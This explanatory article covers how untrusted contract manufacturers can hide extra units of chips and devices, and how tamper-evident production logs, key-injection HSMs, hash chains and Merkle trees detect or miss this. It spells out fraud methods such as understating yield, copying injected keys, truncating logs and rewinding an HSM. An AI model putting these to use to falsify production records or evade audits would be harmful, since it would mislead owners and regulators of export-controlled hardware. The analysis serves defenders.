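# Verifying how many units an untrusted contract manufacturer makes, using tamper-evident production logs

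## How outsourced production works and where extra units come from

In contract manufacturing, one company designs a product and other companies make it. Most electronics are made this way. The design owner sends files and orders to a contract manufacturer. The manufacturer ships the finished goods to the owner or straight to customers, and tells the owner how many units it made, how many failed testing and how many it shipped. The owner often has no other source for those figures. A factory that makes more working units than the owner ordered or knows about is overproducing, and it can sell the surplus for itself.

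A tamper-evident production log is one answer to this problem. It records units, usually in signed and numbered entries, so that a checker can detect whether anyone has altered, reordered or deleted an entry. This makes the count hard to rewrite afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the count was right to begin with, which depends on where in the process the extra units arise.

### From design file to server

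Nvidia's AI chips are a convenient example because the company contracts out every phase of manufacturing and names its main suppliers in its *2026 Annual Report*.

Production starts when the design owner sends a layout file, which describes the geometry of every layer of the chip, to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs. According to *CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014), a proposal for keeping chips locked during testing, the owner also sends test patterns and the correct responses to them. The foundry can therefore both make the chips and identify the defective ones.

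The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, and Samsung both make wafers for Nvidia. TSMC lists mask technology among its services, so one company can have both the masks and the machines that use them. A finished wafer carries many identical dies, each containing the circuitry for one chip. Probes apply the test patterns to every die, and the share that passes is the yield.

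*Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes the usual handover, in which the foundry sends tested wafers to an assembly company. That company cuts them into dies, packages the good ones and tests again, because packaging can introduce defects. These companies are called OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. ASEH's *Operating Model* profiles a large Taiwanese OSAT group whose services run from wafer probing through packaging and final test to electronics manufacturing. Nvidia's data-centre chips need a more specialised packaging step called CoWoS, which mounts the processor die beside stacks of memory that Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung.

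Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package Nvidia's final products. NCC Group's *Secure Device Manufacturing* (2015), a white paper by a British security consultancy, describes this stage for a typical device. The factory receives components, solders them to a board, tests and calibrates the board, fits it into a housing, tests again, configures the product and ships it. A server goes through much the same steps at a larger scale. Each step is often done by a different contractor.

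At every stage, the company doing the work reports its own output. The foundry reports wafers and yield, the OSAT reports how many dies it packaged and how many passed, and the assembler sends test results and logs upstream, which the design owner receives in full or in summary. Walters, Neill and colleagues (2017) observe in *System and Method for Product Registration*, a patent belonging to the cryptography company Certicom, that the owner often never handles the product, apart from some early engineering samples.

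A foundry can hide extra units by underreporting its yield. If it processes W wafers with D dies on each and a fraction y of the dies work, it has W × D × y good dies. For example, 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and a true yield of 75% give 45,000 good dies. If the foundry reports a yield of 70%, it accounts for 42,000 and can keep the other 3,000, even though its wafer count is accurate. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018), a set of university lecture slides, states that the foundry decides or predicts the yield and the owner has no way to verify it. Secrecy about yield is not in itself a sign of cheating. According to NCC Group, contract manufacturers guard their yields closely because prices and profit margins depend on them.

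### How a count goes wrong

The simplest source of extra units is an extra production run. *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) calls this overbuilding, meaning production beyond the contracted amount in order to resell the excess. NCC Group calls it the "Sunday run", in which an operator makes extra units and under-reports output, using the same factory, materials and test stations as the legitimate product. The engineer Andrew Huang suspected something similar behind a batch of irregular microSD cards. Tehranipoor notes that once a mask exists, further chips are simple and cheap to make. This is true of the die but less so of a whole AI processor, because an extra die is of little use without memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, and Nvidia may buy the memory itself.

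A manufacturer can obtain extra units without an extra production run by falsifying test results and reporting good units as scrap. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) names only the fabrication plant as a potential overproducer. Rahman and colleagues also include the assembly site, which seems more accurate, because an OSAT that receives 42,000 good dies can claim that some broke in packaging just as easily as a foundry can understate its yield. Real scrap is also a risk. NCC Group says it is hard to explain to an executive that a stolen scrap board worth nothing can turn into a $1,000 loss.

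Extra units also come from theft. In what Walters and colleagues call "yield shrinkage", an employee takes finished product off the manufacturing line, and the loss looks like ordinary failure. Thieves also take goods in transit, after the factory has counted them.

Leftover keys are a less obvious source of extra units. Many products work only if they carry a secret or certificate that the factory writes into them during manufacture, a step called key injection. If an owner supplies 10,000 keys and gets back 9,800 keyed units, the factory can put the other 200 keys into units that it never reports, and those units will pass as genuine wherever a system checks the key. This risk is the reason for releasing keys only against a credit, which is the number of further units the owner has authorised. Walters and colleagues describe a variant in which a factory receives keys for 50 units of a sophisticated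 product that needs two kinds of key. The factory returns 50 units, as ordered, but of a simpler product that needs only one kind, and uses the other 50 keys in a third product for the grey market.

In diversion, unlike all of these, the count is accurate. The factory makes, logs and ships the right number of units, but some end up with a buyer or in a place that nobody authorised.

### A dishonest company or a dishonest employee

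Writers on chip security routinely describe foundries as "untrusted". This is an assumption made for analysis, not evidence that TSMC or any other named supplier hides units. *SALSy* (2023), a paper on protecting chip layouts, explains that foundries are considered untrusted because design houses neither own nor oversee them.

An "untrusted" manufacturer may itself be dishonest, or it may be honest but have dishonest employees. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) mentions both the untrusted foundry "or a rogue employee of it", and Walters and colleagues acknowledge that a contract manufacturer acting in good faith may employ thieves. Outsiders can also recruit employees. NCC Group reports that attackers have offered factory workers several times their hourly pay to make sure that rogue network equipment was installed and working. An article in the trade magazine Electronic Design describes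 a hypothetical case in which a bribed worker at a smart lock assembly plant hands over the lock's software so that attackers can replace it with a version that has a back door.

When an employee steals units, the company is the verifier's ally. It also loses money and reputation, it has stock records and cameras that the thief does not control, and it can use a production log for its own audits. But a dishonest company can make all its records agree, from wafer starts and test results to scrap notes and shift rosters, so a log good enough to catch a thieving employee may be of little use against management. Conspiracy is harder where goods pass between firms, because the receiving firm counts them itself. That protection is weaker when one company sells masks, wafers and packaging together, as TSMC does.

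### The tools

Six technical terms are needed to follow how a log works.

- A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. Example: a factory that sends the hash of "unit 1041, fail" on Monday cannot pass the record off as "unit 1041, pass" on Tuesday.
- A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Example: phone makers sign a phone's identity number together with a serial number fixed in its hardware, so a copy of the signed number fails the check in another phone.
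- A sequence number goes up by one with each record. Example: a log that contains records 1040 and 1042 is missing record 1041.
- A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and does the signing, decrypting and counting itself. Example: an HSM on the factory floor signs "unit 1041 keyed" with a secret that the factory's staff cannot read out, and some models erase their secrets if anyone opens the case.
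- A chip ID is a unique number fixed in a die during manufacture, often in fuses that the factory can program only once. Example: an ID can include the die's coordinates on its wafer, say column 8, row 12.
- An attestation is a signed statement, by a device or a company, that something about a unit is true. Example: an OSAT signs a declaration that it packaged 42,000 dies in March.

A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. In the last example, the OSAT may have packaged 43,000 units even though its signed statement gives a different count.

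### N and L

Let N be the number of working units the factory made, and L the number of working units in the log. If N is greater than L, what would reveal it?

The log's own checks would not detect unlogged units. If a factory makes 1,100 units and logs 1,000, the log has 1,000 valid signatures and sequence numbers that run from 1 to 1,000 without a gap, because the other 100 units never received numbers. The log lacks completeness, the property that every unit made has an entry. False scrap also leaves usable units uncounted, but in that case every die has an entry and some entries are false. A unit stolen before logging raises N above L, while one stolen afterwards leaves N equal to L and the warehouse one unit short. Diversion also leaves N equal to L, so better counting will not expose it.

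Examining a suspect unit does not help much either. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) presents a test that uses measured features to distinguish genuine memory chips from fakes, but states that the test cannot identify overproduced chips. These chips come from the same unmodified design as authentic ones, so their features match.

The owner may be able to identify an extra chip by its ID. If the owner finds a chip whose ID is not in the database, that chip is among the N but not in L. Tehranipoor points out that if the ID is a stored number, the foundry can copy a legitimate one onto several chips, and the owner is unlikely to find two that match among millions. An ID derived from random variation in the silicon resists copying, but the foundry can still make the extra chip, and the owner still has to find it.

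The remaining evidence comes from outside the factory. NCC Group suggests comparing the numbers of units ordered, built, shipped and activated by customers, which should roughly decrease in that order after allowing for scrap and unsold stock. More activations than shipments would point to a second source of supply. The comparison works only for products that contact the owner's systems, as phones do when a customer first switches them on.

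### What hangs on the answer

Most design owners stand to lose revenue. Walters and colleagues say the manufacturer profits from the surplus at the expense of later demand for the owner's product. NCC Group is less concerned and treats a grey market as a cost of doing business that can even be useful, for example by showing where there is unmet demand, as long as the owner monitors it. On that view, a company may need only a rough estimate of N.

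Safety requires a more accurate count, because even a small surplus can be dangerous. Raj and colleagues note that overproduced chips have the same specifications as the originals, but that the foundry has no obligation to validate them fully before they reach the black market. Rahman and colleagues worry about parts that mostly work correctly and are therefore hard to spot until one fails in a critical system.

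Hidden units matter even more when the product is controlled AI hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips by performance and destination, and its permissions have become fine-grained. According to Nvidia's annual report, the government granted a licence in February 2026 to ship small amounts of the H200, an AI processor, to specific customers based in China, on condition that the chips first pass through an inspection in the United States. Such a limit works only if someone knows which chips exist. The 3,000 hidden dies in the yield example would cost a phone company some sales. If they were AI processors, and their maker could find the memory and packaging to finish them, they would be enough for a substantial computing cluster, and nobody would have submitted them for a licence or an inspection.

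## How a signed and numbered production log works, step by step

Certicom's production log counts keys instead of units. It suits products that need a secret key before they work, or before a larger system such as a satellite radio network accepts them. The design owner supplies encrypted keys, a hardware security module (HSM) at the factory unlocks a limited number of them, and every step is recorded for each key. If every working unit needs its own key, a factory that underreports its yield to hide 3,000 good dies must also obtain 3,000 keys for them.

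The design appears in several related patents. Global Patent Index's *System and Method for Remote Device Registration* (2013) lists filings from June 2005 and February 2006, and Walters and colleagues claim the February 2006 date for their patent. Certicom sold the system as KeyInject and deployed it at the chip maker Micronas.

Certicom's *Injecting Trust to Protect Revenue and Reputation* (2005) describes the two ways owners had until then to get keys to a factory. They could send an encrypted batch, but the factory decrypted it all at once, and the owner could not tell what happened to the unused keys. Or the factory's machines could request each key over a network from the owner's server. That gave the owner more control, but a network fault could stop the production line, and most factories will not start a run until they have everything they need on site, including data. KeyInject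 is a compromise in which the whole batch sits at the factory, but the HSM there decrypts only as many keys as the owner has authorised.

The owner runs a controller, a computer with its own HSM. The factory has a tester, the machine that checks each chip or board, and a server with a second HSM. Keying usually happens during testing, so the tester also writes the key into the unit, using a small program that Walters and colleagues call the key agent.

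### Setting up the factory HSM

Before any product keys are sent, the two HSMs have to exchange keys of their own. The factory HSM generates two key pairs, one for receiving encrypted messages and one for signing the messages it sends. It then sends the owner a set-up request containing its serial number. The owner's HSM checks the request, assigns an identifier to the factory and generates two secret keys that both sides will share, one to protect the product keys sent to the factory and one to protect the reports sent back. The owner's reply contains these two secret keys, the identifier, the owner's public keys and a hash of the message.

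The hash detects accidental damage, but it would not stop an attacker, who could change the message and compute a matching hash. Walters and colleagues therefore want the exchange to take place in a physically controlled environment. Certicom sent new machines to the design owner for registration, then to the factory. This matters because every later check depends on the owner having registered the real HSM and not an imitation. Each HSM gets its own secrets, so a message for one factory is useless at another. The HSM is a plug-in card validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and it erases its memory if anyone tries to extract the contents.

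### Sending keys and credit

Owners often buy keys in bulk. For example, a licensing body issues HDCP keys, which protect video on its way from a computer to a monitor. The owner's HSM encrypts a batch with a single batch key, then encrypts that batch key separately for each factory HSM allowed to open the batch. At this point it also creates the first record for every product key, showing that the owner sent the key to a particular server. The owner keeps this record.

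The factory HSM recovers the batch key, uses it to decrypt the file, checks the file's integrity and selects the keys for the product being made. It then re-encrypts each key separately, and the server stores them on its disk. The factory now has, for example, 10,000 keys that its staff cannot read. The file can be sent over an ordinary network or, as Certicom also allowed, on a DVD, because its encryption and integrity check protect it either way.

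Credit arrives in a separate message called the credit instruction. It contains the HSM's serial number, the factory's identifier, a sequence number, the new credit amount and any changes to the settings. The owner's controller signs and encrypts these contents. The factory HSM decrypts the message, verifies the signature, confirms that the serial number and identifier are its own, and checks that the sequence number is higher than the last one it stored. It changes its credit only after all these checks pass.

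The sequence number stops the factory from reusing an old instruction to get more credits. Suppose instruction 7 grants 10,000 credits, and the factory copies it, uses up the credits and sends the copy to the HSM. The copy's signature is still valid, but the HSM rejects the copy because it has already processed number 7. The next instruction must be numbered 8 or higher, and only the owner can sign one. The HSM also sets its balance to the new amount instead of adding to it, so a factory with 2,000 credits left that receives an instruction for 10,000 ends up with 10,000, not 12,000.

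The HSM returns a signed and encrypted credit report containing the sequence number, the credit balance, the number of refills so far and an error code. In the patent's flow chart, the HSM prepares this report after changing the balance, so the report confirms the refill but does not show how much credit was left before it. *System and Method for Managing Electronic Assets Using Multithreaded Interfaces for Distributed Manufacturing* (Jones, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor design in which the owner can query the balance without adding credit.

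Credit limits a factory to the size of the order only if someone adds up the credit issued and stops refilling it when the total reaches that size. In the version that Jones and colleagues describe, the controller contacts each factory at regular intervals, for example every 30 minutes, and restores the credit to its maximum if it has fallen below a minimum. This keeps the line running, but a factory that uses keys faster gets more of them. Factories also usually have two servers in case one fails, each with its own keys and credit, so the owner has to add up both.

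### From the tester back to the owner

When the tester runs low on keys, its program requests more from the server. The HSM decrypts the requested number, creates a second record for each key to show that it was released to the tester, and sends the keys. The keys are then "in the clear", as Walters and colleagues put it. The tester writes each key into a unit, and its program creates a third record to report the injection. The HSM combines the second and third records into a report and encrypts it for the owner. Certicom specifies that the HSM numbers the records sequentially before it applies the cryptographic protection.

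The system protects some messages differently from others. The table shows the preferred version described in the patent by Walters and colleagues.

| Message | Sender | Signature | Encryption | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up request | Factory HSM | None described | None described | Unspecified check by the owner's HSM |
| Set-up reply | Owner's HSM | None described | For the shared secrets | Hash |
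| Batch of keys | Owner's HSM | Optional | Yes | Hash, authentication code or signature |
| Credit instruction | Owner's controller | Yes | Yes | Signature and sequence number |
| Credit report | Factory HSM | Yes | Yes | Signature |
| Log report | Factory HSM | None described | Yes | Record numbers |

(An authentication code does a similar job to a signature, but both sides use the same secret to make and check it.)

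The last row is surprising, because the log report is the message that records what the factory did. Encryption hides a message's contents but does not always reveal tampering. Jones and colleagues add the requirement that logs should also have integrity protection. In a 2023 data sheet for the current product, Certicom says that it numbers and encrypts all log data so that nobody can alter or delete remote logs without detection.

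Even with an integrity check, a report protected by a shared secret does not prove that the factory produced it, because the owner holds the same secret and could have produced it too. This does not matter to an owner who only wants to know what the factory is doing. In a lawsuit, or in front of an inspector who trusts neither side, the factory could claim that the owner made the report up. The factory HSM already signs its credit reports, so it could sign the log reports too.

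### What a gap means

Each record carries two useful numbers, its own running number and the ID of the key it describes.

A gap in the numbers means a record was lost or removed. To detect missing records, the design uses plain numbering instead of hash chains or Merkle trees, which link records cryptographically.

The owner can use the key IDs to trace how far each key got. If the owner has a record of sending key 812 but no record of its release, the key may still be encrypted on the factory's disk, or the report may not have arrived yet. Walters and colleagues add that the manufacturer may have lost the key, which could be a sign of grey-market activity. If the key has a release record but no injection record, the trouble probably started at the tester that requested it. That can help the factory's management, because it points to one machine and its operators rather than the whole company.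 Walters and colleagues think such evidence could save the business relationship when an employee is to blame. An injection record for a key that the HSM never released should not occur, and would suggest a forged record or a serious fault.

A record that never reaches the HSM leaves no gap in the running numbers, because the HSM assigns them. If the tester's program injects key 812 and reports nothing, the owner can see only that key 812 went to the tester and no record of it came back.

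Records missing from the end of a run leave no gap in the numbering. Certicom therefore requires a usage report for each session before it gives the factory access to more keys. This gives a factory that wants to keep producing a strong incentive to report, but a contractor on its last batch has much less reason to. The most keys that contractor can take without reporting is its remaining credit, so owners have good reason to issue credit in small amounts.

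### An example with 10,000 keys

Suppose an owner sends 10,000 keys to a factory. The HSM releases all 10,000 to the tester, the tester's program reports 9,700 injections, and the owner receives 9,500 good units. The running numbers have no gaps.

The first difference is the 300 keys that the HSM released but the tester did not report as injected. This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as a failed write. Jones and colleagues point out that keys held in a test program can also be lost when the program closes, because the tester may wipe its memory. They propose holding the keys in a separate background program that keeps running after the test program closes. Their system also logs every key as successful, failed or wasted, so the 300 might consist of 120 failures and 180 wasted keys. But someone could also have written the 300 keys into uncounted units and then logged the keys as wasted,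 and those entries would look the same as entries for keys that really were wasted.

The second difference is the 200 units that received a key but never arrived as good units. Some may have failed a later test, particularly if the factory injected the keys at the wafer stage, before packaging. Others may be in a warehouse or on a truck. But the factory may also have reported good units as scrap, or an employee may have stolen them. These 200 units are easier to sell than the 300 keys because they already contain valid keys. To use the 300 keys, a thief would also need 300 spare units.

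In total, 500 keys have no matching delivered unit. If each key went into at most one unit, the factory can have at most 500 extra units with valid keys. Without the log, the owner would have had no upper limit on that number.

Certicom's application note *Defending Against Grey-market Fraud* describes automatic alarms and emails to the owner's staff whenever manufacturing counts and key usage do not match. In practice the two figures will rarely match exactly, so the owner has to decide which differences to investigate.

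The owner should first sort the 300 keys by tester and time. If 280 of them went missing on one machine during a power failure, the owner can check that against the factory's maintenance records. If they disappeared a few at a time, always on the same shift, the owner should be more worried. The log can also include each chip's position on its wafer. Jones and colleagues suggest using positions to trace faults and times to investigate suspected theft.

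To account for the other 200, the owner can ask the factory for the rejects. If the factory really scrapped 200 keyed units, it should be able to hand them over, and their key IDs should match those missing from the delivery. The owner can then destroy the units so that nobody can sell or use them later. Meanwhile, the owner can hold back further credit or disable the factory's server remotely.

If the product contacts the owner's systems when it is used, the owner can also block the 300 keys. No legitimate unit contains them, so blocking them won't affect honest customers. Once the rejects are accounted for, the owner can block their 200 keys too. Certicom says in its note on grey-market fraud that an owner cannot cut off a counterfeit once it carries a valid key. This seems too pessimistic for a product with a log, because the log gives the owner a list of keys that should never appear.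 A unit found with one of those keys is good evidence of an unreported source.

However, Jones and colleagues suggest that the successor design might credit leftover keys back once they are logged as wasted. An owner who credits them without further checks could be replacing keys that are already inside unreported units.

### The weak point is the tester

The first two records come from HSMs, which the factory's staff cannot easily reprogram. The third comes from software on the factory's own tester, which needs the key in readable form to write it into a unit. Walters and colleagues suggest a protected connection between the server and the tester, like the one a web browser uses. This prevents eavesdropping on the cable, but someone who controls the tester can still read the key. They also have the server check signatures on any helper programs that transform keys, but those programs run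 before the tester receives the keys.

Somebody who controls the tester can therefore log a key as wasted and use it anyway. In the example, such a key would be among the 300 missing injections, where the owner can at least see that something needs explaining.

Copying keys is worse, because the log then sets no upper limit on the number of extra units. The tester writes a key into a legitimate unit, reports the injection, and then writes the same key into a second unit. If the factory does this 500 times, the log shows 10,000 keys sent, 10,000 released and 10,000 injected, and the owner receives 10,000 good units, but there are 500 more on the grey market. An honest factory with no losses would produce exactly the same log. The limit of 500 extra units in the earlier example depended on each key going into only one unit.

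In its 2005 overview, Certicom claims that a key, once used, can never go into a second device. This is fair when the tester's software works as intended, because the HSM issues each key once and, under the successor design, the software deletes each key after delivering it. The system therefore prevents accidents, such as an operator loading the same batch twice, but it does not stop a factory from keeping copies of the keys. Certicom's current data sheet still lists contract manufacturers "double programming keys" among its customers' concerns.

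Certicom's *Minimizing the Quality Risks of Outsourcing* describes how duplicates are discovered. A company that assembles devices may notice when it tries to link a key to a serial number and finds the key already in use. Otherwise the two devices may collide later, after both have reached customers. Nobody can then tell from the key which device is legitimate, and the company has to replace one or both. A factory that sells its copies into a separate market, or for use in products that never connect to anything, may avoid such collisions for a long time.

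The alarms have a related problem. They compare key usage with manufacturing counts, and a dishonest company supplies both.

### Splitting the key among contractors

Walters and colleagues propose a second arrangement, separation of duties, in which no single contractor receives the whole key. The owner adds a small circuit, called the registration module, to the chip design and places it on a path the chip needs to work, such as its startup signal. The module transforms the data passing through it, but does so correctly only with the complete key. Without that key, a physically finished chip does not work.

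The owner splits the key into parts, one for each contractor. A simple method uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the key is 1100, the owner can give one contractor 1010 and the other 0110, because the XOR of the two is 1100. A contractor who knows only 1010 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. Real keys are far longer but can be split the same way.

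Walters and colleagues describe a case with two contractors. The owner has a mask made that includes the registration module and sends it to the first manufacturer. This manufacturer produces the wafers, writes the first portion into each chip during wafer testing and reports back through its own HSM. The second manufacturer packages the chips, writes the second portion during final testing and also reports back. The owner then has an injection record from each company for every working chip. If the first manufacturer runs extra wafers and sends them to a grey-market packaging house, that house can do everything except supply the second portion, so the customer receives a chip that doesn't work.

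This works well against a secret extra run at a foundry, and reasonably well against a thief at one company, who would now need an accomplice at another. But it depends on the two companies being independent, which the owner does not always control. In the patent's account of chip production, the foundry hires the packaging and test company. A foundry that chooses that company can more easily find one willing to collude, and a foundry that does its own packaging needs no accomplice.

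The patent also makes a stronger claim. If each contractor uses the metering system, the owner will detect collusion even among all of them "due to incomplete log reports" and can stop sending keys. Whether this is true depends on how the contractors collude.

If the colluding companies use keys without reporting the injections, the claim holds, because the HSMs at both stages have recorded the release of each portion and the owner can see that the injection records are missing. The owner can make this kind of fraud even harder by sending the second portion only for chips that the first contractor has reported injecting with the first. In the example above, the second contractor would then receive 9,700 portions instead of 10,000.

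But the companies can report every injection truthfully and lie about what happens next. They finish 9,700 working chips, deliver 9,500 and say that the other 200 failed the final test. Every key still has a complete set of records. The owner sees a scrap rate of about 2%, which may or may not look high for that product, and has to find the rejects to check the claim.

The claim fails completely if the two testing companies copy the portions. Each company handles its own portion in readable form, so together they can write both into as many blank chips as the foundry makes, while their HSMs report only legitimate ones. The damage depends on whether each chip needs a different key, which the patent's claims leave to the owner. If all chips from one mask accept the same key, the companies have to learn it only once, but copying portions between chips fails if each key depends on something unique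 in the chip's silicon. The registration module also has to withstand attack by a foundry that has the full layout. Researchers have since tested chips with locks of this general kind in the laboratory.

### Decrypting inside the chip

A more direct way to prevent copying is to keep the key encrypted until it is inside the chip. Jones and colleagues describe an optional security circuit that does this. Each chip generates its own ID and private key, then establishes a temporary secret with the factory HSM. The HSM encrypts the product key with this secret, so the tester can pass the key along but can't read it. The log records the chip's ID with the key, so each key belongs to one identifiable chip. Certicom sells a similar option, which encrypts keys "all the way to silicon". The owner must build the circuit into the chip from the start, which may be why this protection is optional.

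In this version, the chip checks that it is talking to a genuine factory HSM, but Jones and colleagues state that the HSM does not need to check the chip, because they treat the chip as trustworthy by definition. A program on the tester could perhaps imitate a chip, complete the same exchange and receive a key that it can read. The owner could prevent this by registering the ID and public key of every genuine chip beforehand and having the HSM refuse all others. Jones and colleagues provide for registering each chip as soon as it passes wafer testing, but this information also reaches the owner through the factory's tester.

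## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it leaves out

A gap in the numbering of Certicom's log reveals a lost record. Since the 1990s cryptographers have developed stronger protections, some of which work even when the factory runs the computer that stores the log. But all of these methods protect only entries already in the log, so a factory that makes 1,100 units and logs 1,000 can still pass every check.

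### Hash chains

A hash chain links each record to the one before it. When a record arrives, the logging computer hashes it together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

H is the hash function, mᵢ is record number i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash from the record before. The newest hash depends on every record so far. If the factory changes record 1,041 from "pass" to "scrap", that record's hash and every later hash change. Deleting the record or swapping it with its neighbour has the same effect. An owner who noted the hash after record 2,000 can detect the change by recomputing the chain from the records, because the final hash will no longer match. The noted hash is a commitment, because it fixes all 2,000 records without revealing them.

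The owner needs a copy of that hash that the factory cannot replace. Without one, the factory can edit record 1,041, recompute the 959 hashes after it in a fraction of a second and present a consistent chain, because the hash function uses no secret. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, warns that an attacker who replaces the whole log and every outside checkpoint can build a new, fully consistent chain. The factory's signature doesn't prevent this, because the factory can sign the new version too.

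### Keys that the machine destroys

Sending each hash to the owner immediately would solve this, but many machines are offline for long periods. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes a design for a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted server, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank.

The machine and the server start with a shared secret key. For each entry, the machine encrypts the data, extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the newest hash. It then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001 but cannot work out any earlier key. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The attacker can delete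 old entries but cannot forge replacements. The server still has the starting key, so it can derive every later key and check every entry.

Schneier and Kelsey warn that once an attacker takes over the logging machine, it writes whatever the attacker wants, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, reproduced a mailing-list message in which Kelsey repeated the warning that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

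Forward security is therefore better suited to catching a dishonest employee than a dishonest company. If a technician breaks into the log server on Thursday night to hide a week of thefts, he can't change the entries already logged since Monday without detection. But managers who plan to cheat from the first day can save the starting key before the machine deletes it, and then forge any entry they like. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) prevents this, but the HSM still records whatever the tester's program reports.

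Ten years later, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik found a weakness in how outside inspectors would use the design. An inspector copies the log, checks the hash chain and asks the trusted server to confirm only the last authentication code. An attacker who has broken into the machine can alter entries it has not yet sent to the server, recompute the chain and produce a valid final code. The codes on the altered entries no longer match, but the inspector doesn't check them. The server will detect the changes only when it receives the log and tests every code, which may be much later. A factory inspector should therefore treat a log that has passed this quick check as provisional.

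### Signed logs in a working HSM

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010; RFC 5848) is an internet standard that adds signatures to syslog, a common system for sending computer logs. The logging device collects the hashes of several messages and signs them together in a signature block. The block also gives the number of its first message, how many messages it covers and its own place in the sequence of blocks. A checker who has the block for messages 31 to 40 but not message 36 knows that message 36 existed and what its hash was. If the whole block is missing, the checker can see a gap in the block numbers.

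Some commercial HSMs work this way. According to *Audit Logging*, Entrust's manual for its nShield HSMs, every message has a sequence number, and each signature block covers up to ten messages. The HSM also logs a "heartbeat" every 15 minutes and then signs any unsigned messages.

The manual also shows how an owner can lose these protections. Entrust's example program for checking logs does not detect the deletion of a complete group of messages along with its signature block, because it does not check the sequence numbers for gaps. The HSM also sends its messages over UDP, a network protocol that does not guarantee delivery, so a factory that deletes entries can blame the network.

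The default settings matter even more for counting units. The HSM always logs when keys are created or deleted, but it logs their use for signing or decrypting only if somebody has switched that option on for the key. An owner who kept the defaults could have a valid log that doesn't show how many product keys the HSM had decrypted.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain becomes slow as the log grows, because proving that one record belongs to the chain requires a hash for every record that follows it. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) avoids this with a Merkle tree. The logging computer hashes every record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, serves as the commitment.

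To prove that unit 1,041 is in the log, the factory supplies the unit's record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The checker combines them step by step and compares the result with the root. The number of hashes in the proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up. For ten million units, the proof contains 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A hash chain of the same length would need five million hashes on average, or 160 megabytes.

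Crosby and Wallach tested their design on 80 million log entries, which they made by repeating four million real server messages 20 times. A proof for a randomly chosen entry took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs are larger than the simple calculation suggests, partly because every node of their tree also carries searchable data. On one core of a 2007 desktop computer, their program added 1,750 signed entries per second. They put the rate at 10,500 if other hardware did the signing, and at 38,000 if other hardware also computed the roots and answered audit requests. Even at the slowest rate, logging ten million units would take about 95 minutes, so computing power is no obstacle for a factory.

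A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that the log has only grown. An inspector who has the roots from March and April can ask the factory to prove that the April log contains every March record, unchanged and in the same place. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, these proofs were between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes long. The inspector can follow the log for years while storing only the latest root. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has the same structure.

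Crosby and Wallach also let each node of the tree store a summary of the records below it, such as a sum. If a good unit counts as 1 and a scrapped unit as 0, the total at the root commits the factory to L, the number of working units in the log. The owner could also request every entry marked as scrap, with a proof that none has been left out, and use that list to ask for the rejects themselves. But the proof covers only entries in the tree, so it cannot reveal units that the factory never logged.

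### Shortening, rewinding and duplicating a log

Editing an entry or deleting one from the middle changes every later hash in a hash chain and the root of a hash tree. A checker can detect either change with one copy of a later hash or root held outside the manufacturer's control. Other attacks produce an internally consistent log, so the checker needs more information to detect them.

The simplest attack is to delete the end of the log. If a log has 10,000 entries and somebody deletes the last 400, the remaining 9,600 still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and show that Schneier and Kelsey's design and two similar ones did not stop it. A thief is also most likely to want to delete the latest entries, because they cover the theft. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine does write a closing entry and destroy its key when a log is finished. A thief cannot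 forge that entry afterwards, but it does not protect a log that is still in use.

Ma and Tsudik's solution is to merge the signatures on all the entries into one and erase the separate signatures. The merged signature is valid only for the complete set of entries, and a thief cannot remove the last 400 signatures from it without having the separate ones. Another solution is to record the log's length somewhere safe. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for cloud computers, keeps the total number of entries and the counter values of the first and last ones, so it detects missing entries at either end. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) has an outside party keep past roots and the number of entries each covered.

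The owner can also require a heartbeat, a signed entry that the factory's HSM sends at a fixed interval, say every 15 minutes, even when the production line is idle. The factory can then delete at most about 15 minutes of entries before the owner notices that a message is overdue.

Rewinding is more dangerous because it lets a factory use the same numbers twice. Suppose the factory copies the HSM's memory after entry 5,000 and keys 500 units. It then restores the copy and keys 500 different units. Both batches receive the numbers 5,001 to 5,500, and the factory reports only the second. The restored HSM also has its old credit balance. It has no record of any credit instruction that arrived after the copy, so it would accept it again.

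The main defence is to keep the counter in hardware that can only count up and that nobody can restore from a copy. *CVM-Store* relies on such a trusted counter, whose values never repeat, even across different logs. Kelsey and colleagues require a number that increases every time the logging device restarts. A device that cannot guarantee this must always report zero, so the checker at least knows the guarantee is missing.

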